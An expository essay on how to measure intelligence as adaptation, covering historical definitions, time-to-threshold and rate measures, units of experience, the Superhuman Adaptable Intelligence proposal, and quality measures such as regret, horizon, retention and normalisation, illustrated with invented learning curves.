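# Measuring Intelligence as Adaptation: Speed, Quality and Generalisation

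## What it means to adapt, and what must be fixed before it can be measured

Intelligence as adaptation is the view that a being is intelligent if it can become competent in surroundings that are new to it. Psychologists have defended versions of this view since the early twentieth century, and some AI researchers now prefer it to defining intelligence by the tasks a machine can do. Measuring intelligence on this view means watching someone or something learn, and recording how quickly performance improves (speed), how good it is during and after the improvement (quality), and how far the ability to improve extends to unfamiliar surroundings (generalisation). Several researchers have tried to combine these measurements into one number. Whether such a number makes sense depends partly on what counts as adapting, which ordinary usage leaves vague.

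An *agent* is anything that observes and acts, such as a person, an animal, a program, or an AI model together with the software around it. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, including the rule that scores its behaviour, and *reward* is the score that rule assigns. For example, if a rat runs through a maze with cheese at the far end, the rat is the agent, and the maze, the cheese and the scoring rule are part of the environment. The rule might give one point for reaching the cheese and subtract a little for every wrong turn. Each run through the maze is a *trial*, and a *learning curve* plots the rat's score against the number of runs it has had. The *horizon* is the length of interaction over which performance counts. If the horizon is thirty runs, everything after the thirtieth is ignored.

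### From Stern to the AI researchers

The German psychologist William Stern gave the classic definition of intelligence as adaptation in 1912, in a book on testing schoolchildren's intelligence. He defined it as a person's general ability to adapt their thinking consciously to new demands. *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts* (Heinemann, 2023) uses the translation "general intellectual adaptability to new tasks and conditions of life". Drilled performance and skill at only one kind of problem don't meet this definition, because the tasks must be new and the adaptability general.

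Stern introduced the intelligence quotient in the same book. Alfred Binet, whose test Stern built on, had compared a child's mental age (the age at which a typical child performs equally well) with the child's real age by subtraction. Stern instead divided mental age by real age (Kovacs and Pléh, 2023, *William Stern*), so an eight-year-old who does as well as a typical ten-year-old gets 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The quotient became far more famous than the definition, but it measures something different. A test score shows what a child can do on the day, and testing doesn't involve observing the child adapt. Stern later criticised how people used the quotient. In 1938 he allowed it some value as "a first crude approximation" but warned against treating it as the whole of someone's intelligence.

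Vocabulary and arithmetic tests measure what people have learned, and testers infer from the scores how well they learn. Colvin explained in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium that the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed in 1921, that such scores are evidence of adaptability only if everyone taking the test has had the same opportunity to learn the material. That may be roughly true of pupils in one school system, but it is clearly not true of a person and a computer program, which is a good reason to measure the learning itself.

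Rudolf Pintner, in the same symposium, gave a definition close to Stern's. He thought of intelligence as the ability to adapt oneself "adequately to relatively new situations in life". For him, this included getting along well in all sorts of situations and implied "ease and rapidity in making adjustments". His definition already contains quality, generalisation and speed, though he did not ask how to weigh them against each other.

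*Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* lists adaptation to the environment as a point of agreement both in 1921 and in a later symposium of experts. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and about a fifth of them contain some form of the word "adapt". Others express the same idea in different words, such as Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" and Roger Schank's remark that intelligence means getting better over time. Many definitions don't involve adaptation, such as Edwin Boring's, which defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

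Legg and Hutter drew three recurring features from the collection: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They condensed these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formal version, universal intelligence, sums expected reward over all computable environments. The definition no longer mentions adaptation, which Legg and Hutter regard as implicit because an agent that could not adapt would hardly succeed in a wide range of environments. That is plausible for any agent with limited prior knowledge (the useful information it holds before the test begins), but it is an assumption about agents and does not follow from the definition.

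Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of advanced AI by whether the system must be able to *do* tasks from the start or to *learn* them, and they want to return the focus to learning. They argue that defining intelligence by performance requires testing an ever-growing list of tasks, while defining it by learning gives an obvious quantity to measure, the time the system needs to learn a new task. This is a little too optimistic, because half of their own notion of adaptability is the range of tasks a system can learn, which is just as open-ended.

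*A Definition of AGI* (2025) assigns only 1% of its total score to a component called "Adaptation". This component covers the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on performance, which is a narrow part of what Stern meant by adaptation.

### An exact definition

For measurement, the following will do: adaptation is improvement in an agent's performance in an environment, caused by the agent's experience there.

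The causal clause matters because a rat may run the maze better on the tenth run for reasons other than experience, such as being hungrier that day or someone having moved the cheese nearer. To isolate the effect of experience, the experimenter compares the practised agent with an unpractised one under the same conditions. This is easy with a program, since one can run a fresh copy, but animals and people require a control group. If p(t) is an agent's performance after t trials, and p(0) is the same agent's performance without any, then the amount of adaptation after t trials is p(t) − p(0).

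This is a definition by outcome, which not everyone would accept. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) discusses the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang sees adaptation as more a matter of effort than of result, because an agent can make the best use of what little it has and still fail. In a survey of experts that Chen cites, Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Wang has a point, since even the best learner would fail in an impossible environment. But effort, unlike performance, is hard to observe from outside. With the outcome definition, however, every score depends on how hard the environment is.

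Adaptation is easy to confuse with existing skill. An agent that performs perfectly on its first trial cannot improve, so p(t) − p(0) stays at 0. It may have learned the skill elsewhere, as people usually have. Stockton (1921), in *The Definition of Intelligence in Relation to Modern Methods of Mental Measurement*, argued that a habit that has become mechanical no longer takes intelligence to perform, but is still evidence that the person used intelligence earlier. Similarly, a program's skill might be evidence of its programmer's intelligence. The same concern motivates François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, which he defines as skill-acquisition efficiency.

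Biologists use "adaptation" in another sense, to mean a fit between an organism and its surroundings that helps it survive and reproduce. A population can acquire this fit through natural selection without any individual learning anything. Some psychologists want to keep the biological sense. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, proposes to ground intelligence in evolutionary theory and to ask whether supposedly intelligent behaviour helps to perpetuate the human and other species. That is a serious question about what intelligence is good for, but it gives no guidance on how to score a chess program or a person learning a card game.

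Finally, robustness is performance that does not drop when conditions change. Chen imagines a person and an AI system that both train on recognising faces in Japan and then recognise faces correctly in the Netherlands or Kenya, and counts this as successful adaptation to a new environment. By the definition above, it is robustness, because both performed well from the start in the new country and did not improve there. When conditions change, a robust agent's learning curve stays level, while the curve of an agent that adapts without being robust dips and then recovers.

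### A lookup table, a cockroach and a thermostat

A program could consist of one table that lists the best action for every situation in a given environment. It would score perfectly there, but by the definition it would not adapt, because it would have nothing left to improve. In an environment its table does not cover, it would fail on the thousandth trial just as it did on the first, so it seems right to say that it does not adapt. Such a program is also a problem for definitions that count tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes the objection that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can nearly satisfy such a definition while missing its point, and that sufficiently broad pretraining can be mistaken for learning.

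However, a table that lists an action for every possible *history*, meaning everything the agent has seen so far and not just its current observation, can reproduce any learner's behaviour exactly, including its early mistakes. Its learning curve will rise, so it counts as adapting, because the definition is based only on performance. Such a table would be too large to build in practice, since ten possible observations per step produce 10^100 possible histories after a hundred steps. But the example shows that we cannot tell from a learning curve alone how an agent improves.

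Chen uses the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that withstands freezing and high pressure, to argue that "adaptation to the environment" is far too broad a definition of intelligence. Colvin made the same complaint in 1921, since the phrase also covers the instincts of ants and bees. Under the narrower definition, a cockroach's ability to survive almost anywhere counts as fitness and robustness. Adaptation requires evidence that an individual cockroach does better in some environment after experience of it, such as runs through a maze that get shorter over twenty attempts.

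A thermostat responds to its surroundings by switching the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Stockton gave a simpler example in 1921, that of iron rails lengthening in the heat. He conceded that one can say the rails "are adapted" to the temperature, but denied that they adapt themselves. Unlike the rails, the thermostat contains a mechanism that acts, but it always applies the same rule and holds the temperature no better with practice, so its performance curve is flat. A thermostat that records how long the house needs to warm up, and starts the boiler earlier each week until the timing is right, does adapt, though only in a single environment and within narrow limits. This definition, which some people will find too generous, only settles whether there is any adaptation to measure. The learning thermostat differs from a child mostly in how far its ability extends.

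### What the measurer has to fix

A learning curve means little until the measurer has settled five things, and a different choice on any of them can reverse a ranking.

The most obvious thing to fix is the set of environments, since nobody can test an agent everywhere. Chen makes this objection to a proposal to add up an agent's results over all the environments it could face. The list is endless, Chen argues, so every real test uses a selection, and the selection introduces a bias. *Adaptive Intelligence* similarly warns that an intelligence test for people is itself a particular kind of situation, more familiar to those with an advanced Western education. The measurer should at least choose the environments before seeing anyone's results.

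The performance scale also needs a defined bottom, top and spacing. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is no match for the best computers. If 1.0 stands for the best human play, Carlsen is at the top. If it stands for the best program, he is lower down, and every human learner's measured progress is smaller. The problem with spacing is subtler. If the scale is the share of correct answers, going from 0.1 to 0.2 removes a ninth of an agent's errors and going from 0.8 to 0.9 removes half, yet both count as a gain of 0.1.

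Experience also needs a unit, which could be trials, single actions, hours or joules. A program may play a thousand games in the time a person plays one, so a person who learns faster per game can still learn more slowly per hour.

The measurer also has to choose the horizon, because an agent that leads after twenty trials may trail after two hundred.

Finally, an evaluation must specify what counts as part of the agent. This matters especially for AI systems because a model usually works inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. A model whose parameters stay fixed during the test may still improve from trial to trial if the harness saves its notes, and may stop improving if the harness deletes them. The choice matters even more when engineers adjust the program between trials. If the engineers count as part of the agent, even a lookup table adapts, because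 they can add rows to it.

### Three agents

A small invented example makes the choices concrete. Fix one environment, a performance scale from 0 to 1, and the trial as the unit of experience. Let performance after t trials be

p(t) = p_end − (p_end − p_start)·e^(−t/τ)

Here p_start is the agent's performance before any experience, p_end is the level it approaches in the long run, and τ (tau) is the number of trials it takes to close about 63% of the gap between the two. Real learning curves have plateaus and sudden jumps that this formula smooths away.

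Agent A has p_start 0.1, p_end 0.7 and τ 10. Agent B has p_start 0.1, p_end 0.95 and τ 50. Agent C already knows the environment and scores 0.8 throughout.

| Trials of experience | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

B overtakes A after about 61 trials and C after about 87. Chen describes two students much like A and B, one quick at first and slow near the end, the other the reverse, and asks how anyone could decide which is more intelligent when most learning has no definite endpoint. Chen uses the example to object to defining intelligence as learning efficiency, arguing that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The objection does count against summarising a learner by a single rate. Reporting the whole learning curve avoids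 the objection but doesn't give a single number.

Any of the three could be argued to be the most intelligent. A gets close to its best within a few dozen trials, B ends up far better, and C outperforms both for the first 86 trials without having learned anything during the test. C is the hardest to judge because its line would be just as flat if it were a gifted learner that had met this environment before or a lookup table that somebody else had filled in. We also can't tell from one environment how A, B or C would perform in the next.

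## Speed: how quickly an agent becomes competent

Agent A gets close to its best within a few dozen trials, so it looks like the fastest learner of the three in the example, but that depends on how we define speed. Broadly, speed is how little experience, time or other resource an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. Researchers usually measure it by the number of trials an agent needs to reach a threshold, the rate constant of a curve fitted to its results, or how much it improves in a fixed number of trials. These measures can rank the same two agents differently.

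### Time to threshold

*Time to threshold* is the amount of experience an agent has had when its performance first reaches a level chosen by the measurer. In symbols,

T(θ) = min{t : p(t) ≥ θ}

which is the smallest number of trials t at which performance p(t) is at least the threshold θ (theta). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training programs by reward, gives almost the same formula and adds that the threshold can include a safety condition. For example, the count might stop only when service quality exceeds 0.85 while the rate of violations stays below 0.01.

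For the invented learning curves, the formula works out to

T(θ) = τ·ln((p_end − p_start) / (p_end − θ))

as long as θ lies between p_start and p_end. To reach 0.6, A needs 10·ln(0.6/0.1), or about 18 trials, and B needs 50·ln(0.85/0.35), or about 44. To reach 0.75, B needs about 72 and A never arrives, because it levels off at 0.7.

| Threshold | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
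| 0.60 | 18 | 44 | 0 |
| 0.75 | never | 72 | 0 |
| 0.90 | never | 142 | never |

C's time to threshold is zero for any threshold of 0.8 or lower, even though C has learned nothing. So a time to threshold means little unless we also know the threshold and the agent's starting level.

The main advantage of this measure is that its ratios are meaningful. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) recommend fixing a target and counting the steps to it for this reason in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation programs. We can easily interpret a claim that one program reaches the target ten times sooner than another, but a claim that its result is twice as good is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how much harder the better result is to reach. Counting trials also avoids some of the trouble with spacing on the performance scale, because the count stays the same if we stretch the scale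 and move the threshold with it.

But the ratio still depends on the threshold. A is about 3.4 times as fast as B to reach 0.2 and 2.5 times as fast to reach 0.6, but B is faster for thresholds of about 0.7 and above.

Papers differ in how they set the threshold. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) sets it at 90% of the best final performance among all the compared methods. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) uses 95% of maximum performance, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 99%. Applied to B, whose best performance is 0.95, these rules give times to threshold of 110, 144 and 225 trials. If the threshold depends on the best method in the comparison, adding a stronger method lengthens the other methods' times.

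When a threshold is near a plateau, a tiny change in it can change the measured speedup a lot. In *DARE* (2026), a paper on training language models, a method called SNIS reaches 67% on a set of mathematics problems in 42 training steps, against 118 for the baseline. The paper describes placing targets close to the baseline's plateau to keep such speedups informative. That is reasonable, since an easy target would hardly separate the methods, but a learning curve rises slowly just before it flattens. Agent A, for example, needs 18 trials to reach 0.6, 41 to reach 0.69 and 64 to reach 0.699.

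Some runs never reach the threshold. Leaving them out would make an unreliable agent look faster than it is, so *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* also reports what share of 30 runs succeeded. Hansen and colleagues instead calculate how long an agent would take if it started afresh after every failure. If half of an agent's runs fail after 200 trials and the other half succeed after 40, one failure precedes each success on average, so the expected time is 240 trials. This method can't give a time for A at the 0.75 threshold, since none of its runs would ever succeed. It also requires wiping the agent's memory between attempts, which is hard to do with a rat.

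An agent can also cross the threshold by luck and fall back. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* describes an experiment with 400 training trials in which people counted as successful learners only if they reached 80% correct at least 60 trials before the end and stayed there. Some people reached 80% but then kept drifting above and below it. They did not count as successful learners, although they would have if the rule had required only a first crossing.

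Using many thresholds avoids the need to choose one, a choice that Taylor and Stone (2009) call potentially arbitrary in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. They point out that a range of thresholds produces a curve of times instead of a single number. *Benchmarking Learning Efficiency in Deep Reservoir Computing* (2022) reduces this to one number by averaging 1/T(θ) over a set of thresholds, with each weighted by θ. The score is therefore the sum of θ/T(θ) divided by the sum of the thresholds, and a threshold that is never reached contributes zero. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and times rounded up to whole trials, A scores about 0.095 and B about 0.035. A scores higher even though only B ever reaches 0.8, because the low thresholds have short times and so dominate the score. C, which is at 0.8 on its first trial, gets the maximum score of 1.

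### Rate constants and fixed numbers of trials

A *rate constant* measures how quickly an agent closes the gap between its current performance and its eventual best. In the example it is 1/τ, which is 0.1 per trial for A and 0.02 for B, so A is five times as fast. The rate constant has the advantage of not requiring a threshold, but it is relative to the agent's own ceiling. An agent that improved from 0.10 to 0.12 with a τ of 2 would be nearly useless, yet its rate constant would be five times as high as A's.

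A rate constant also describes a learning curve only if the curve has a particular shape. According to *Refining the Law of Practice*, individual curves are closer to exponential, and the power law that psychologists long believed in was an artefact of averaging over people. Under both laws, improvement slows steadily from the start. But some people learn slowly, then faster, then slowly again, and one constant can't describe that.

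Another problem with real data is deciding how much of the curve to fit. Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students differ a lot in what they know at the start but learn at remarkably similar rates. They had fitted a straight line to students' practice records in 27 datasets, measuring performance as the log-odds of a correct answer. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, those at the same percentiles needed about 8 and 7 attempts.

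*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. One likely reason is that learning curves flatten, so a straight line through the early attempts is steeper than a line through all of them. For A and B, a line from the start to the tenth trial rises by 0.038 and 0.015 per trial respectively, but a line to the fiftieth trial rises by 0.012 and 0.011, which makes the two look almost equally fast. Lee and colleagues don't decide between this explanation and others, such as tutoring software moving students on once they have mastered a skill. Students may therefore differ in learning rate more than Koedinger and colleagues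 thought, but the large differences in starting level remain.

The remaining measure is improvement after a fixed number of trials, p(t) − p(0). After 10 trials A has gained 0.38 and B 0.15, while after 100 trials A has gained 0.60 and B 0.73. C has gained nothing at either point, which is a more sensible result than a time to threshold of zero. This measure also always gives an answer, because every real run has a fixed budget, as *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) points out. However, someone has to choose the number of trials, and here that choice determines whether A or B ranks higher.

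Improvement scores can also favour agents that start badly, since they have more room to improve. *The time course and characteristics of procedural learning in schizophrenia patients* compared reaction times in groups of patients and healthy people as they practised a skill. The most severely ill group improved by 24% in the first three days and the other two groups by 9–10%. According to the study, this larger gain should not be read as faster learning, because the severely ill group was slower overall and may have learned more slowly.

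### What meta-learning researchers mean by speed

*Meta-learning* means training a system on many related tasks so that it learns the next one faster. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent that practises racing on tracks of varying slipperiness. On a new track, it can already drive and only has to learn how slippery the track is.

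Hoppmann and Scholz complain that the field has no agreed way of measuring adaptation speed, even though fast adaptation is the purpose of such training. Papers often show it only implicitly, in plots and tables, which makes results hard to understand and impossible to compare quantitatively across papers. Taylor and Stone had already concluded in 2009 that none of the usual measures suited comparisons between different domains.

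The survey therefore defines *adaptation speed* as the slope of the learning curve on a new task, or how steeply the agent's error falls with each training step. *Sample-efficiency* is how steeply the error falls with each additional example, however many training steps the agent needs to learn from it. The two can differ because an agent can go over the same ten examples a thousand times. Both definitions use the error on the training data, so an agent that merely memorised its examples could look fast, though Hoppmann and Scholz note that one can substitute another measure of error.

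These definitions clarify what a paper is reporting, but they don't produce a ranking by themselves. The slope changes along the curve. At the start A improves by 0.06 per trial and B by 0.017, but after about 16 trials B is improving faster. Comparing two papers also requires the same tasks and scoring, and Hoppmann and Scholz acknowledge that putting rewards from different tasks on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent.

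Measuring speed also requires deciding whether to count earlier training. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting only the time an agent spends on the new task and counting the total. Suppose one program trains for a million trials and then needs only 10 trials for each new task, while another needs 500 trials per task with no preparation. On a new task alone, the prepared program is 50 times as fast, but it needs fewer trials in total only after about 2,040 tasks. Ignoring the preparation makes sense if we want to know how the agent will perform from now on, but not if we want to know how efficiently it learns.

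### The choice of clock

So far the unit has been the trial, but *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) also lists processor time, wall-clock time, episodes and actions as ways to measure time to threshold. One could also count examples, computing operations or joules. Two new agents, D and E, illustrate how much the choice of unit matters. Both reach the same threshold from the same starting level. D needs 50 trials of 60 seconds each and draws 20 watts. E needs 2,000 trials of half a second each and draws 500 watts.

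| Clock | Agent D | Agent E | Faster or cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 50 | 2,000 | D |
| Seconds | 3,000 | 1,000 | E |
| Energy (kilojoules) | 60 | 500 | D |

D needs one-fortieth as many trials as E, but E finishes in a third of the time D takes. Both measures of speed are valid. D is the better learner if each trial risks breaking a robot, while E is better if trials run in a simulator and someone needs the result soon.

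Each measure of learning speed has limitations. Counting actions, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does, leaves out how long the agent thinks between them. Counting examples leaves out how often the agent studies each one. Elapsed time depends on the equipment, and running many copies of the agent at once can shorten it without reducing the total experience. Hansen and colleagues avoid processor time because it varies with the programming language, the coding style and the machine. The number of computing operations depends less on the machine, but there is no obvious way to count the operations in a rat's brain. Energy use can be measured in both rats and computers, but researchers still have to decide whether to include the power station's losses or the rat's body heat.

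*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad and Razi, 2024) compared living neurons in a dish with learning programs at a simplified version of the video game Pong. The programs were limited to about as many samples as real-time play would supply, and under that limit the neurons learned faster. This is evidence that the neurons need fewer samples, but not that they would learn in less time than a program allowed to play simulated games at full speed.

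When similar programs are compared, it often matters less whether speed is measured by wall-clock time or by samples or computation. *RL-IF* (2026) compares two ways of selecting training data and reports both samples and running time. The new method is more efficient on average in all six environments by samples and in five of the six by time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. It finds that reductions in computation track reductions in wall-clock time well, as one would expect when everyone trains similar models on the same hardware. The same agreement shouldn't be assumed when a program is compared with a person or a dish of neurons.

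### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose measuring progress in AI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks. Their goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain.

The argument starts from the premise that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made us good at what survival required, and we fail to notice how bad we are at most other things. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have objected that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, a brain with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Every agent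 anyone will measure has such limits, so the reply seems good enough for their purpose.

If people are specialised and still very useful, an AI needn't be general to be useful either. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that specialists will win because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks will do worse at each than one that concentrates on a few. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem (roughly, that no learning method is best for every problem) and AlphaFold, a program built specifically to predict protein structures. But they concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so whether specialists win depends on the tasks.

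Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a good goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that existing goals do not meet all three criteria. In their view, universal intelligence is not feasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. They argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent if they call those abilities general, and that definitions requiring good performance at most economically valuable work are not assessable because the list of tasks keeps growing. They therefore choose the speed of learning as their metric.

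Defining intelligence as adaptation doesn't commit us to measuring speed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also puts adaptivity at the centre, but it measures progress by how many settings engineers still have to choose by hand, and acknowledges that this measure is crude and open to gaming. If we do choose speed, we still need a threshold for competence, a clock, a starting point and a set of tasks.

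The SAI definition sets a threshold of sorts by requiring the system to exceed humans, but it doesn't specify whether that means a typical person or the best in the world. In the invented environment, A reaches the human level first if that level is 0.6, but never reaches it if it is 0.75. Tasks outside the human domain have no human level to exceed. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject benchmarking against humans as a general policy, which makes it harder to see where their thresholds would come from.

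The starting point is a bigger problem. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that absorb a great deal of general knowledge beforehand and can then handle a new task after a few examples or none. An agent that needs no examples has a time to threshold of zero. As with C, this doesn't show whether the agent learns well or already had the answers. The proposal has no rule for taking prior knowledge into account.

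The definition includes non-human tasks only if they have utility. Goldfeder and colleagues use this restriction to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks, but acknowledge that they have not yet defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria, but consider the choice largely separate from their argument and leave it to other work.

That is a fair answer if the aim is to persuade researchers to build fast-learning specialists, but it doesn't work for measurement. A specialist might learn a protein task in 10 hours and a laundry task in 1,000, while a second system learns either in 100. If both tasks are equally useful, the specialist averages 505 hours and the other system 100. If the protein task has 95% of the utility, the specialist's weighted average falls to about 60 hours, below the other system's 100.

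## Quality: how good the adapted behaviour is

Quality covers how badly an agent does before it reaches the threshold and how much it improves afterwards, neither of which time to threshold shows. One learning curve gives at least four measures of quality: first-trial performance, final performance, average reward over a horizon, and regret. Taylor and Stone described versions of the first three in their 2009 survey of transfer (using experience from one task to learn another), and researchers still use them.

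### Four measures from one learning curve

*First-trial performance* is p(0), which is 0.1 for A and B and 0.8 for C. Taylor and Stone list a related measure called *jumpstart*, which is the increase in first-trial performance that comes from practice on a different task. If C would have scored 0.1 without its earlier experience, its jumpstart is 0.7. Both measures matter to anyone who needs good behaviour straight away, but neither depends on what the agent learns in the new environment.

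The *final level*, or asymptotic performance, is the long-run level p_end, which is 0.7 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.8 for C. Taylor and Stone warn that it can be hard to tell whether an agent has finished improving. After 50 trials A has reached 0.70 and B only 0.64, so an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that A ends up better. Hoppmann and Scholz report that meta-learning papers use "asymptotic performance" for the result after a full, standard training run, which at least gives a practical stopping point.

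*Average reward over a horizon* is the total reward divided by the number of trials, H. Taylor and Stone use the total, which is the area under the learning curve. For the invented agents the average is

average = p_end − (p_end − p_start)·(τ/H)·(1 − e^(−H/τ))

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible behaviour. If the best possible behaviour earns 1 on every trial, regret over 200 trials is 66 for A, 52 for B and 40 for C. In a single environment with a fixed horizon, regret ranks agents exactly as average reward does. However, it makes it easier to see where the losses come from. Once a learning curve has flattened,

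regret ≈ H·(1 − p_end) + τ·(p_end − p_start)

The first term is the permanent shortfall, which grows with every trial, and the second is the one-off loss from learning. This gives about 0.3H + 6 for A and 0.05H + 42.5 for B. B loses about seven times as much as A to learning, but afterwards it loses only 0.05 per trial, while A loses 0.3.

### How the horizon decides the ranking

| Horizon (trials) | A's average | B's average | C's average |
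|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

B outperforms A from trial 61 onwards, but because B starts slowly, its average overtakes A's only after about 134 trials. Similarly, B performs better than C after 87 trials but has a higher average only after about 282.

The choice of horizon therefore determines how much speed counts relative to final quality. In the regret formula, H multiplies the permanent shortfall but not the reward lost during learning, so slow learning matters less over a longer horizon. Taylor and Stone note that a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will eventually collect more reward than a fast one, and they consider total reward most suitable for tasks with a well-defined duration. If a robot will work 100 shifts before being scrapped, the horizon is 100 shifts. Intelligence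 has no natural duration, so the choice of horizon for measuring it is much harder to justify.

Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, doesn't avoid the choice. If each trial counts about 1.2% less than the one before, A and B tie over an unlimited horizon. A wins if the discounting is steeper, and B wins if it is gentler. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo also objects, in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (2010), that discounting gives the most weight to an agent's first actions, when it is typically still exploring.

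### Whether old competence survives

An agent may get worse in one environment as it learns another. *Retention* is how much of its earlier performance it keeps after new learning, and a learning curve from one environment can't show this. Suppose agent A reaches 0.7 in one maze, trains in a second, and then scores 0.5 when tested again in the first. It has lost 0.2, or 29% of its earlier performance.

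*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) measured retention in two ways for a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Performance maintenance* is an agent's later performance on a task minus its performance when it first learned the task. For A, this is −0.2. *Backward transfer* is performance on an old task after learning a new one, divided by performance on the old task just before. For A, this is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The ratio can exceed 1 because learning a new task sometimes improves an old skill.

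One of their experiments shows why retention should be measured separately. Two versions of a program learned to recognise household objects, one group at a time. The first used experience 3.4 times as efficiently as a program trained on a single task, and the second 1.6 times. But the first also forgot far more, with a performance maintenance of −20.8 against −0.4 for the second, although its results varied widely between runs.

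Agents built on language models can forget even when the model itself never changes, because the harness stores their memories. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same probe task before they had any experience, again after five warm-up tasks chosen to help, and then at intervals during 100 further tasks. The agents could not learn from the probe, so any change in their score came from the other tasks.

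Yang and colleagues define *forgetting* as the average amount by which later probe scores fall below the score after the warm-up, counting scores above it as zero. They count improvements separately, so that gains at one point don't hide losses at another. Comparing later scores only with the first attempt can miss forgetting. In a sequence made up mostly of unhelpful programming tasks, the agent HippoRAG-v2 scored 7 percentage points higher on later probes than on its first attempt, the largest improvement of the eight agents, but its forgetting was 16 points. The published figures imply that the warm-up had raised its score by about 17 points and that later experience took away about 10 of them.

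How an agent stores experience matters a great deal. *LifeMem* (2026) compares four memory methods on a task that involves acting in a simulated environment, and finds that backward transfer, measured as a difference, ranges from −29 points for one method to +15 for another. Task order matters too. Yang and colleagues found that presenting the same tasks in a different order can change which agent ranks higher. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that robot-control models with extensive earlier training forget little when they learn new tasks in sequence.

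Retention scores are easy to misread, because an agent that never learned anything has nothing to forget. A lookup table would have a backward transfer of exactly 1. Retention is therefore informative only alongside the level of performance the agent retained. How quickly an agent recovers a lost skill also matters, since relearning a maze in two trials is much less of a problem than learning it from scratch. Baker and colleagues tried to devise a measure of recovery but failed.

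### Normalisation

To average results from several environments, the measurer needs a common scale. The usual formula is

normalised score = (agent's score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

The low reference is often the score of a random policy, which chooses every action at random. The high reference may be a person's score or the best possible score (the optimum). Suppose random play scores 100 points in a game, a person scores 500 and perfect play scores 2,000. An agent that scores 700 points gets 1.5 on the human scale and 0.32 on the optimal scale.

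Subtracting a low reference removes the effect of an arbitrary zero point. Taylor and Stone give an example in which one agent scores 1,000 points and another 500, so the first scores 100% more. If each agent played 500 rounds and the designer added a point per round for taking part, the totals would be 1,500 and 1,000, and the advantage would fall to 50% with no change in behaviour.

A random policy is a poor reference when it does nearly as well as a person. If random play earns 100 points and a person earns 110, an agent that earns 150 gets a normalised score of 5. The agent could score only 0.1 in each of nine other games and still average 0.59 over all ten.

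A score normalised against a person depends on which person is chosen and how much practice they have had. Taylor and Stone point out that someone could also manipulate a comparison of learning gains by choosing the task. If people are already good at the task, earlier training will hardly help them, so a program that gains a lot from such training will look impressive even if it performs terribly.

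The optimum doesn't depend on anyone's skill, but it is usually unknown. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) instead uses the final reward of an agent trained on one task until it stops improving. This is a reasonable estimate, but an agent that benefits from related tasks might exceed it, which would make that agent's estimated regret negative.

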